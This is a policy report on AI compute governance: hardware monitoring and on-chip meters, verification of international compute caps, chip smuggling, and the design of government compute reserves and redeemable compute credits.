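In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari's scale adapts technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate a technology's maturity from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a proven system).

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
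| Near-term | 4–6 | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip meters, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, without a panel of experts, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along. Some methods have more than one rating. Software that recognises training runs, for instance, is rated deployable among cooperative users but only near-term against those who try to fool it. In general, the methods a national regulator needs are ready or nearly ready, while most of those needed for a treaty are still being researched.

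The on-chip meter is the most important of the unfinished methods, and Ansari describes three designs for it. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops its part of the chip when a usage allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. A second puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The cheapest would use the performance counters already in H100s, but Nvidia designed those to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari would use the existing counters for cooperative domestic firms and the sealed enclosure for international agreements.

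Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to get them into wide use. If work had started in April 2026, the meters would reach wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. But governments can require new chip features only while a few friendly countries make most of the chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade as early as about 2032 or last until about 2036.

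A breakable meter is good enough against a company if tampering with it costs more than buying a permit. Governments have better laboratories, but even they would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. A flaw that a state secretly introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip at once.

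### Chips that run only on keys or tokens

Unlike a meter, a lock on the chip could stop the computing when the permits ran out. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines three versions of such a lock. The chip needs a steady supply of cryptographic keys or tokens, and without them it stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed. The author mentions possible funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, but claims no expertise in this kind of design.

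In the coin-fed version, a group of chips shares a digital wallet. To do a batch of operations, a chip has to spend tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can recover them. If one token covered 10²⁰ operations, A's permit would become a million tokens, or 50 for each of its 20,000 chips. Each chip would spend one about every three days, so A would surrender its permit just by running its machines. The weak point is the proof a chip needs that it has spent the token, because a forged proof would let its owner compute without spending tokens.

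The signed-message version connects each chip to a hardware controller, which could serve many chips. The chip sends a request to perform a certain number of operations, and the controller approves or refuses it. Both sign their messages with secret keys to prevent forgery. The cryptography is already widely used, but the chip's communication software would have to resist tampering.

In the stored-key version, the manufacturer builds a list of hashes into each chip. A hash is the output of a formula that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The regulator holds the secret number, or key, behind each hash, and the chip performs a set amount of work when it receives that key. If each key unlocked one day's work, a chip would need about 1,800 hashes to last five years, which would fit in less than 60 kilobytes. This design is simpler, but the chip must permanently disable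 each key after one use and can never do more work than its original list allows.

In the coin-fed version, firms could trade the tokens directly. A stored key would work in only one chip, so firms would have to trade permits in an ordinary registry and exchange them for keys. The signed-message version could work the same way. In a comment below the post, the author writes that a token as a tradable asset is "not at all important to the core idea". The token's main use is to provide a public record, so that one body can monitor the computing while another controls it. The post also describes a combined system in which a chip spends tokens and a controller checks the public record before releasing the keys.

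Whichever version a government chose, it would have to stop chips from requesting more keys than they need and saving them, because saved keys, like banked permits, would allow a sudden jump in compute. It would also have to persuade people to buy locked chips, which would probably cost more and would require their owners to accept outside control, while unlocked chips would remain on sale unless the law banned them. The post suggests a government could offer heavily subsidised computing on locked chips. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as requiring R&D, so this design is a proposal without a working prototype.

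### Privacy and state surveillance

This monitoring would produce sensitive records. A rival who saw a bill for 69 million accelerator-hours could infer that a developer was training a large new model. If the developer's wallet were on a public ledger, anyone could watch the run progress. Officials could misuse the information too. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could use tools such as chip registries for their own ends.

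The regulator doesn't need to see everything a customer runs. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing could reveal even less, because secure hardware in the chip would check whether a job followed the rules and send the regulator only the result. But according to Ansari, confidential computing did not yet work in April 2026 for jobs that use many GPUs together, as every frontier training run does.

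The threshold mostly determines how many people the regulator watches. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* assumes that nobody today could collect 5 to 10 percent of the world's consumer hardware without attracting attention. If so, a registry could leave out home computers for now and cover only data-centre chips. A lower threshold would bring in smaller users, and some international proposals set it very low.

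### Declared sites and missing chips

The deterrence condition also applies between rival states, but a court can't fine the United States or China. The penalty for cheating is whatever the other side does in response, such as cutting off chip supplies or abandoning its own limits. A government could expect an enormous gain from cheating if it believes that a lead in AI would give it lasting military superiority. The other side also has to detect the cheating before the forbidden model is finished.

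Several proposals would therefore gather AI chips in declared sites that outsiders can monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the draft text of such an agreement, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers human extinction a real risk of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how they are used. It would also restrict dangerous AI research but let people keep using today's AI systems. Scher and colleagues would introduce the agreement in stages, and they count the risk of authoritarianism among its trade-offs.

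*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that set numerical limits are MIRI's draft and the proposals by Miotti, by Aguirre, and by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The last of these would create a global "Compute Pause Button" that restricts access to compute to prevent dangerous training. The table converts hardware limits into H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ operations a second.

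| Proposal | Training runs it would ban | Runs needing a licence or monitoring | Hardware needing a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

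MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used in the largest training runs today. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a smaller site is unlikely to break the ban on its own. But such a low threshold could bring many university laboratories into the system.

Inspectors would have to check that each declaration was both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A declaration is correct if the declared chips are doing what the state claims, and complete if there are no other large computing jobs at the declared sites or elsewhere.

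Some of these checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors would also have to verify that the known chips were not being used for a large training run and that the results of model tests were genuine. Both tasks are harder because cameras can't show what a chip is calculating.

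*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Satellites can look for large buildings and waste heat without a government's permission, and energy data can help identify large clusters. These methods would probably miss a small or well-hidden site, so inspectors would also need to compare the number of chips factories made with the number at declared sites. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder than nuclear material to detect at a border.

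The lower the compute limit, the more accurate this count must be. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, reports that Plan A would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". Out of a million H100s, 15,000 would be untracked. Wired together and running at 40 percent of rated speed, they would need just over five years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but about two days to perform 10²⁴. The count could therefore be adequate to enforce Miotti's or Aguirre's ban but not MIRI's.

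The number of missing chips could already be large. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against chip smuggling, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If these were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months, though they are probably scattered among many buyers. According to Fudan University, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to verify their location. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that two months later the White House recommended exploring the same idea. Such a rule would help the United States enforce its export controls, but it would not let China check anything about American chips.

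### Registries, inspectors and shared control

A registry would be an easier first step than a cap. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium, supported by the G7 countries and open to every country. Owners of large clusters in member states would report each cluster's location, capacity and any change of ownership to a Global Compute Registry. They would also have to verify users' identities and report what the clusters were used for. The proposal includes no inspections, so the registry would be only as accurate as the reports it received. Still, negotiators would have some basis for setting a first cap, unlike the EU when it started its carbon market.

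*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines self-reporting with investigations by independent evaluators. But its draft text only commits states to negotiate the protocol for these investigations, probably the most difficult part, at a later date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules and a Secure Chips Agreement to limit the spread of advanced chips. The chip agreement would build on existing export controls, so cutting off a country's chip supply could become the penalty for breaking the rules, though this would be a weak threat against a country that made its own advanced chips.

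Plan A would add a production cap for each country. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The reviewer considers the cap on robots the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, because the United States and China have no obvious way to divide the total. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. The positions would probably be reversed for AI chips, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

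An international market in permits would make dividing the cap between countries even more contentious. Permits would go to whichever country paid more, so one side could buy the lead that the other had hoped to prevent. Rival governments would be more likely to agree on fixed national quotas and let firms trade only within their own country.

Plan A is less vulnerable to secret projects than a near-total freeze. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, reports the argument that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects, which would continue to grow. Under MIRI's draft, the open projects would stay far smaller than today's largest training runs, so even a modest secret project could overtake them.

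The risk in Plan A is that both sides would have far more compute if the agreement collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a collapse is a bigger danger than secret projects. The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's compute if the deal broke down. This would increase the penalty for cheating, but a false alarm could lead to an attack on data centres, and a government might doubt that its rival would carry out the threat.

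Joint custody is a less violent way to give each side power over the other's machines. Ansari describes proposals in which a large training run could start only after several governments had approved it with cryptographic keys. If every government had to agree, any one could block the others' research by refusing to sign or not answering. If a majority were enough, a group of allies could outvote a rival. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the method speculative.

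### Why might a state refuse?

An inspection that shows how a country uses its chips might also reveal military work, valuable algorithms or weaknesses in its security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses this conflict between transparency and security, and the difficulty of proving a negative. An honest government can show inspectors every site it has declared and still be unable to prove that it has no others. It will have to grant more access if its rival is more suspicious.

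Governments may also resist giving foreigners control over machines their economies depend on. Remote off-switches would give the United States and a few other chip-producing countries power over everyone else. The IAEA, by contrast, can't switch off a nuclear plant, and it inspects only with the consent of the states involved. Sharing the keys to the switches among many governments would reduce this imbalance but would still leave each country dependent on the others.

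China has a further reason for distrust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls on AI largely to the idea of compute governance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that such controls have made compute contested. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a cap was another way to preserve the American lead, especially if it allocated permits according to current hardware holdings.

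Smaller countries might object to accepting inspections without gaining much influence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a passage in Plan A in which a training practice is banned everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Under that rule, the United States and China would largely decide what everyone else could do.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now, without waiting for new chips. This would avoid the years needed to develop on-chip meters, but governments and companies are likely to resist such openness. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in advance. Those measures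 would have to cover more than the known companies, because auditors at OpenAI or DeepSeek could not find a military project running on undeclared chips.

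## What would a government compute reserve hold, and what has been tried?

Besides limiting what firms do with their chips, a government can secure computers for public use. Several countries already have working public research computing, and companies have pledged large amounts of computing time to American scientists. Emergency reserves are much less developed. The United States has had a blueprint for one since 2021 and later opened a small pilot office, but the reserve is still a proposal.

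### Idle, shared or on call

A government could keep hardware idle until an emergency, take over machines that researchers use every day, or pay commercial data centres for the right to use their machines first. As a rough illustration of the costs, suppose officials want 6,000 H100s for a 90-day emergency, and each H100 costs $2.35 an hour to own, house and run, the contract rent in March 2026. The activation times in the table are estimates.

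| Form | Yearly cost | Time to activate | Who bears the cost of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | $124 million | Hours if installed, months if boxed | The government |
| Shared machines | $41 million | Days, if officials already have the authority | The agency, which replaces its machines anyway |
| First call on commercial machines | A retainer, plus rent when used | Days to weeks | The commercial owner |

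Switching off the idle machines would save little, because electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour accounts for only about 10 cents of the hourly cost. Storing the chips in boxes would be cheaper because they wouldn't need a data centre, but in an emergency someone would have to find a building with 7.5 megawatts of spare power, plus more for cooling, and wire everything together.

Hardware also loses value while it sits idle. The compute a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so after hardware has spent five years in storage, the same money would buy four to nearly six times as much compute. The reserve's share of world capacity would fall even faster, to about an eighteenth of its original level in three years if that capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

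The US plan is based on shared machines. It comes from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) suggests that the government pay for about 20 percent more capacity than an agency needs. Researchers would use the extra machines in normal times, and in return the agency would give up a much larger share in an emergency.

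In the example, an agency that needs 10,000 H100s for everyday research would own 12,000 and promise 6,000 of them for emergencies. The reserve adds only the cost of the extra 2,000. During a 90-day emergency, researchers would be 4,000 machines short and lose 8.6 million accelerator-hours. The extra machines would give them 13.2 million over the rest of the year, a net gain, though that would not help a team with a deadline during the emergency. The agency has to keep its hardware reasonably modern for its everyday users, which is expensive. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Partners With AMD, HPE to Build 2 AI Supercomputers at ORNL*, two new machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee involve more than $1 billion of public and private investment.

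A first-call contract is probably the cheapest form. If the emergency came once in ten years and the government then paid three times the normal rent, the rent would average about $9 million a year. The government could pay a retainer of up to $114 million a year before idle machines became cheaper. The owner would replace old chips to keep its other customers, but the contract would have to specify performance, or the government might get the owner's oldest machines. The main risk is that the owner can't move its customers off the machines in time.

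### The COVID-19 consortium

The best evidence on sharing compute comes from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which operated from March 2020 to May 2022. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, describe how they and others set it up in about a week. IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March 2020, and five days later the founders had a website and a way to receive proposals. The first project started on 26 March, and researchers had submitted 100 proposals by 9 May.

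Each member agreed to a short statement, rather than a contract, that it would provide computing and expertise for free, at its own risk and without liability to the others. The members borrowed a system that the National Science Foundation (NSF) already used to handle nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year. Scientists reviewed each proposal for its likely benefit, its feasibility and the team's experience with supercomputers. A second committee then matched it to a machine, and the host usually gave the researchers access within a day or two.

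The consortium began with about 300 petaflops and grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops and 50,000 GPUs. A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations a second, which supercomputer centres usually quote for 64-bit arithmetic, so it isn't comparable with the 16-bit ratings of AI chips. According to the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's website, nearly half of the total came from two machines. Summit, at Oak Ridge, had 200 petaflops. Japan was still installing Fugaku but opened part of it a year ahead of schedule, contributing about 89 petaflops.

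These totals describe the machines the members owned, most of which kept doing other work. The DOE Office of Science (2021) reported that 11 consortium projects had received 1.42 million node-hours on Summit, a machine made of 4,608 linked computers, or nodes. That equals about 13 days of the whole machine and was slightly more than half of Summit's pandemic allocation, so all COVID-19 work took less than 5 percent of its time over roughly 18 months. The National Science and Technology Council nevertheless found that the diversion of machines and staff had delayed other research. The load on Summit may have been heavier than average in the first months, and other centres may have given up more. Nobody could calculate the total across members because they had no common accounting system.

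The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. By the end of 2021 these had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other outputs. A team at the University of Tennessee found three approved drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells. Engineers at Duke University simulated the air flow in a ventilator shared between patients, and used the results to apply for emergency approval. Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic "mixed", although they had good reason to present it favourably. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did less well than basic science.

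They attribute this partly to the medical teams' inexperience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data, and weak links with front-line services. More hardware would not have solved any of these problems. The consortium could start quickly because it had no contracts, but this also limited it to openly publishable research, so drug companies could not use it for confidential work. Europe was slightly better prepared. According to Medical Xpress (2021), PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centres, had long planned a fast-track call for free computing time in a crisis and launched it in early 2020.

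### The blueprint and its pilot office

The 2021 blueprint was an attempt to make the consortium permanent. Its reserve would be a network of computing centres, cloud companies and experts with agreements already in place. A programme office would define what kinds of crisis should activate it, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. The office would run at least one exercise a year and plan how to return the machines to their usual users. Unlike the consortium, the reserve would accept confidential and security-related work.

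The Council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to connect the machines another $2 million. The 20 percent of extra capacity would cost far more, since an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing would need another $100 million. The Council asked the public for ideas before it wrote the blueprint but received only seven responses, one of them from the consortium's own executive committee.

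The plan was first tested in August 2024, in a tabletop exercise where participants talk through an imagined crisis. In *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, Cohen and Patel (2024) describe how 20 experts, mostly from government, considered a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but that getting the legal authority to share them could take months and might require a new law or a presidential order, even during a crisis.

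The exercise also raised questions that the blueprint had left open. The participants could not say how serious a crisis should be before the reserve responds. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many for the reserve to join, but a reserve that waited for a crisis on the scale of COVID-19 would almost never be used. The reserve's leaders also had to decide whether it would mainly support research, such as predicting how volcanic ash will affect the climate, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. Evacuation planning needs an answer within hours, so a reserve that takes several days to review scientific proposals would be of little use. Cohen and Patel recommended more exercises, with companies and disaster specialists taking part.

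The pilot office belongs to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. In April 2025, NITRD's staff list included a programme manager for the office. In February 2026, the office's web page named the Defense and Energy departments, the National Institutes of Health and NSF among its members, but not FEMA. The latest activity on the page was a workshop in March 2025. The office may have done unpublished work, but there is no sign that it has ever activated a reserve or acquired any machines.

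The page also compares the reserve to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of emergency medicines, whereas the blueprint compared it to civilian aircraft and merchant ships that the military can call on. The plan itself has probably not changed, because the office still describes its task as coordinating access to other people's machines, even though a stockpile suggests something the government owns and stores.

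### OpenAI's letter on strategic compute

On 26 May 2026 OpenAI sent congressional leaders a letter about a different kind of reserve. In it, Lehane asks Congress and the administration to secure "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, energy supply and technical staff dedicated to running advanced AI for the government. He wants the machines to be secure, under government control and regularly replaced. He leaves the size, budget and method of purchase to Congress and the administration.

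Lehane's main argument is that new AI models appear every few months, but a government takes much longer to install the hardware to run them. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because it was already in place, the laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security research when the model became available. He also cites a *New York Times* report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, and urges Congress to plan beyond a single payment.

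The comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve supports only part of this argument. Both would protect the government against a shortage of something it can't quickly replace. But the petroleum reserve stores crude that refiners can buy when supplies are interrupted, while strategic compute would serve the government's own work. Unused chip time also can't be stored for later, as oil can. Lehane acknowledges "distinctions" without naming them. The machines he proposes would be busy most of the time, like Venado, so they would have little spare capacity in an emergency unless officials decided in advance which work to stop.

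OpenAI would gain from the plan because the government would pay for the hardware and OpenAI is one of the few companies with frontier models to run on it. The letter also promotes two of OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes, Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, in the passage arguing for more compute. But OpenAI needs chips too, and a large government order would compete with its own. The argument about timing may still be right, but one successful installation at Los Alamos doesn't show how much hardware the government needs or that it should own the machines.

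### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model

*The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an article in The Hill by Katherine Carroll, argues against government stockpiles. Carroll is a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She worries that the military could suddenly need to retrain its AI systems during a war, which could take thousands of GPUs. The military now does its classified computing in separate, guarded data centres, and a programme called Stratus is adding GPUs to them. Carroll thinks that stockpiling GPUs for a surge would leave expensive machines idle between crises and take chips from commercial buyers during a shortage, and might still not provide enough for a conflict with China.

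She would instead let the military run classified work in commercial data centres under emergency conditions agreed in advance. Companies and investors put an estimated $320 billion into AI hardware in 2025, and the government would get priority access to some of it. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which has worked since the early 1950s. Airlines promise aircraft and crews to the US military in return for the chance to compete for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up aircraft in three stages, depending on the size of the crisis, and the airlines have 24 to 48 hours to get them ready. It has called up aircraft three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, when it used 18.

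Parts of this would work well for compute. The government would pay for capacity only when it needed it, and the companies would keep the hardware up to date. Annual exercises like those in the 2021 blueprint could check that the machines were really available.

The incentive is weaker for cloud companies, though. Military business matters to many airlines, but even the $9 billion for the spy agencies equals less than 3 percent of spending on AI hardware in 2025. Cloud companies might therefore demand a high retainer. They would also have to remove paying customers, some of whom have reserved whole clusters for years. An airline can put its passengers on a later flight, but a developer whose training run is interrupted may have no other cluster on which to restart from a saved copy. The contract would also need to name a specific site, since a large training run needs closely connected chips.

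Security is the hardest part. US rules confine classified work to facilities that the government controls, whereas commercial facilities may employ foreign nationals. Carroll would rely on software that controls who can see the data and removes it afterwards. Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government information this way. She accepts that software controls can fail, but argues that the risk may be worth taking if the arrangement cuts the time to retrain a model from weeks to days. She gives no cost estimate or evidence for the time saved. Her proposal includes research on how to run classified work on these systems, so the military could not depend on them for that work yet.

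Carroll and Lehane disagree less than their proposals suggest, because they have different work in mind. It makes sense for the government to own or lease machines for its steady need to run AI models for intelligence and cyber defence. A first-call contract better suits a rare surge, since machines held for one would otherwise stand idle. The military would still need some classified capacity of its own in case the commercial data centres failed or the security approval came too late.

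### How do researchers get public compute?

Public research computing is the most developed kind of reserve. The largest American effort to widen access to it is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It started as a pilot in January 2024 for researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. Researchers apply with a project, and successful applicants get time on a suitable system owned by the government or a company. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were early partners, and NSF later added Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs.

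The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making the programme permanent. A new operations centre will coordinate the partners and train users. The programme uses computing resources from many owners, so its size changes with what they contribute. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would need $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has instead relied on existing federal machines and private contributions. This costs the government less, but researchers depend on companies continuing to contribute.

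CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no machines to allocate yet. The plan first appeared in the vetoed bill SB 1047, and a narrower law, SB 53, revived it in 2025. SB 53 calls for a group of academics, officials and others to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027. The report is supposed to recommend who should get access. This work depends on funding from the legislature.

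India subsidises the use of privately owned machines. In March 2024 its government approved about ₹10,300 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with a little under half for compute. Private companies offer accelerators at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By the end of 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 accelerators at a subsidised rate of around ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

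A percentage subsidy protects users from higher prices better than the fixed voucher described earlier, but the government can't be sure what the programme will cost. If an accelerator-hour costs $3 and the government pays 40 percent, the user pays $1.80. If the price doubles, the user pays $3.60 and the government's share rises from $1.20 to $2.40. India limits this risk by agreeing prices with providers in advance.

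Any of these programmes could double as an emergency reserve if its users accepted in advance that they might have to give up their machines. NAIRR would be the easiest to adapt because it already has applications, partners and user accounts, which the COVID-19 consortium had to borrow or do without. But an emergency role would make NAIRR less attractive to researchers, who would need compensation, such as the extra capacity in the 2021 blueprint.

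### Donated credits for the Genesis Mission

The largest recent American commitments are credits from companies for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. More than 15 federal agencies will contribute to the mission and use a shared platform that the Department of Energy built for data, compute and AI tools, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including compute credits, access to models and some direct funding. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits at the same time.

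In October, Politico cited two anonymous sources in reporting that a new company called National Compute planned to give the mission another $100 million in credits. The White House declined to comment. The Romanian news site Antena 3, which relayed the report, describes the credits as a kind of voucher or prepaid subscription. Researchers could spend them only on computing and could not turn them into cash.

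National Compute pools machines from several suppliers and sells access to them. Users can pay for what they need, reserve capacity for larger projects or connect their own systems. The company aims to assemble 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and says that suppliers have allocated 750 megawatts so far. By the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips, 750 megawatts could power about 600,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. The company also promised each public-sector user $100 in credits. Leodex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute* gives a rate of $4.89 an hour for one B200. At that rate, $100 would buy about 20 hours, and the $100 million donation would buy about 20 million hours, or the use of about 2,300 B200s for a year.

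On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. National Compute isn't on the full list in The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, but AMP is, with a pledge of $100 million. Like National Compute, AMP pools GPUs from different owners, and Leodex connects it with Anjney Midha, whom Antena 3 names as a co-founder of National Compute. National Compute's pledge and AMP's are therefore probably the same donation, though neither company seems to have confirmed this.

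The $2.4 billion is a poor measure of computing capacity until the agencies publish how many hours of computing they receive. According to The Vanguard USA, the White House did not explain how the companies valued their pledges, when they would deliver them or how the agencies would share them. A company that values spare machine time at its list price can announce a large gift that costs it much less. The total also includes software and may repeat some of the commitments from July.

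Amazon Web Services has given the most detail about how its credits will work. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that the company will provide up to $50 million over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners. The agencies and partners submit proposals, and Amazon applies credits for approved projects to their existing contracts. The credits resemble a discount on a bill, so researchers have nothing to sell.

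None of the companies has announced a way to trade its credits. National Compute's can't be exchanged for cash, and Amazon's are tied to a particular customer's contract. The other pledges give too little detail to rule out transfers between research teams, but nothing suggests a market for the credits. In this report's terms, the credits are vouchers funded by companies instead of taxpayers. They are also promises of future service from firms that need the same machines for paying customers, and there is no public reserve to draw on if those firms fail to deliver.

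## How would a credit redeemable from a hardware reserve work?

An issuer would first acquire accelerators and then sell or give away credits redeemable for time on them, unlike the Genesis Mission's donors. No government appears to issue tradable credits backed by accelerators it holds, and nobody seems to have published a full plan for doing so. The parts of such a scheme exist separately in a proposal for a private currency, a Chinese trial and private tokens that finance GPUs.

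Unlike a voucher, a credit redeemable from a hardware reserve gains value when the price of renting compute rises. A reader of *Just Compute*, a forum post that proposes a charity to buy chips for researchers, gives this as a reason to hold GPU-hours instead of money, since GPU-hours would become much more valuable if AI learned to automate scientific research.

### From issue to cancellation

Suppose a government owns 10,000 identical accelerators, each available 90 percent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so this reserve can supply 78.84 million accelerator-hours a year, or 6.57 million in an average month. The government issues one credit for each accelerator-hour the reserve can supply in the first year.

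When a credit is issued, a registry gives it a serial number and records its first owner. A laboratory that later drops its project can sell its credits, and the registry replaces its name with the buyer's. A transfer doesn't change the number of claims on the reserve, but it can change when owners make them. Credits that 500 universities would have used throughout the year might end up with one developer that wants to use them all in March.

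To redeem 10,000 credits, the laboratory asks for 100 linked machines for 100 hours. The operator checks who will use them, reserves the machines and freezes the credits so that the laboratory can't sell them in the meantime. When the job ends, the registry cancels the credits. Otherwise the laboratory could present them again, and the reserve would owe more hours than it had sold.

The terms also have to cover breakdowns. If the machines fail after 60 hours, the registry could cancel 6,000 credits and return 4,000. That is fair if the laboratory saved a copy of its work, but if it didn't, it has lost all 60 hours of computation.

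### Why can't the reserve store hours?

Unlike gold in a vault, unused accelerator-hours cannot be saved for later. Suppose the 78.84 million credits are not tied to a date and nobody redeems any for six months. The reserve can then supply only 39.42 million more hours that year, half of what it still owes, even though no hardware was stolen or broken and no credits were oversold.

The opposite problem occurs if holders present all the credits in January. The reserve can honour 6.57 million of them, or about 8 percent, and the other 72.27 million have to wait. A gold vault with one ounce for each certificate could redeem them all as fast as its staff could hand over the gold.

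Full backing therefore depends on how quickly the issuer promises to deliver. The same machines could back 78.84 million credits if the issuer may choose when in the year to deliver. If holders may choose the month, only 6.57 million credits can safely be outstanding at once. If they may choose the hour, the limit is about 9,000, the number of machines working at any moment.

An issuer could deal with a rush in at least four ways. The table applies each to the January example, with rent at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour.

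| Remedy | Result in January | Who bears the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Dated credits | The reserve honours all 6.57 million January credits | Holders of later dates who need time now |
| Queue | The average wait is six months | Holders who apply late |
| Auctioned slots | An hour costs up to 12 credits | Holders with few credits |
| Cash settlement | The issuer owes about $170 million | The issuer, and holders who can't find machines |

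Dated credits divide the year's supply into twelve monthly series. An August credit gives no right to January time, so a laboratory that needs January time has to buy January credits from someone who can wait. Unused credits expire with the hours they represent, so they don't add to claims on later months. The drawback is that dated credits are less convenient and have twelve different prices. The issuer also needs a margin for breakdowns. If availability fell to 80 percent, the reserve would supply 5.84 million hours in the month and fall 11 percent short.

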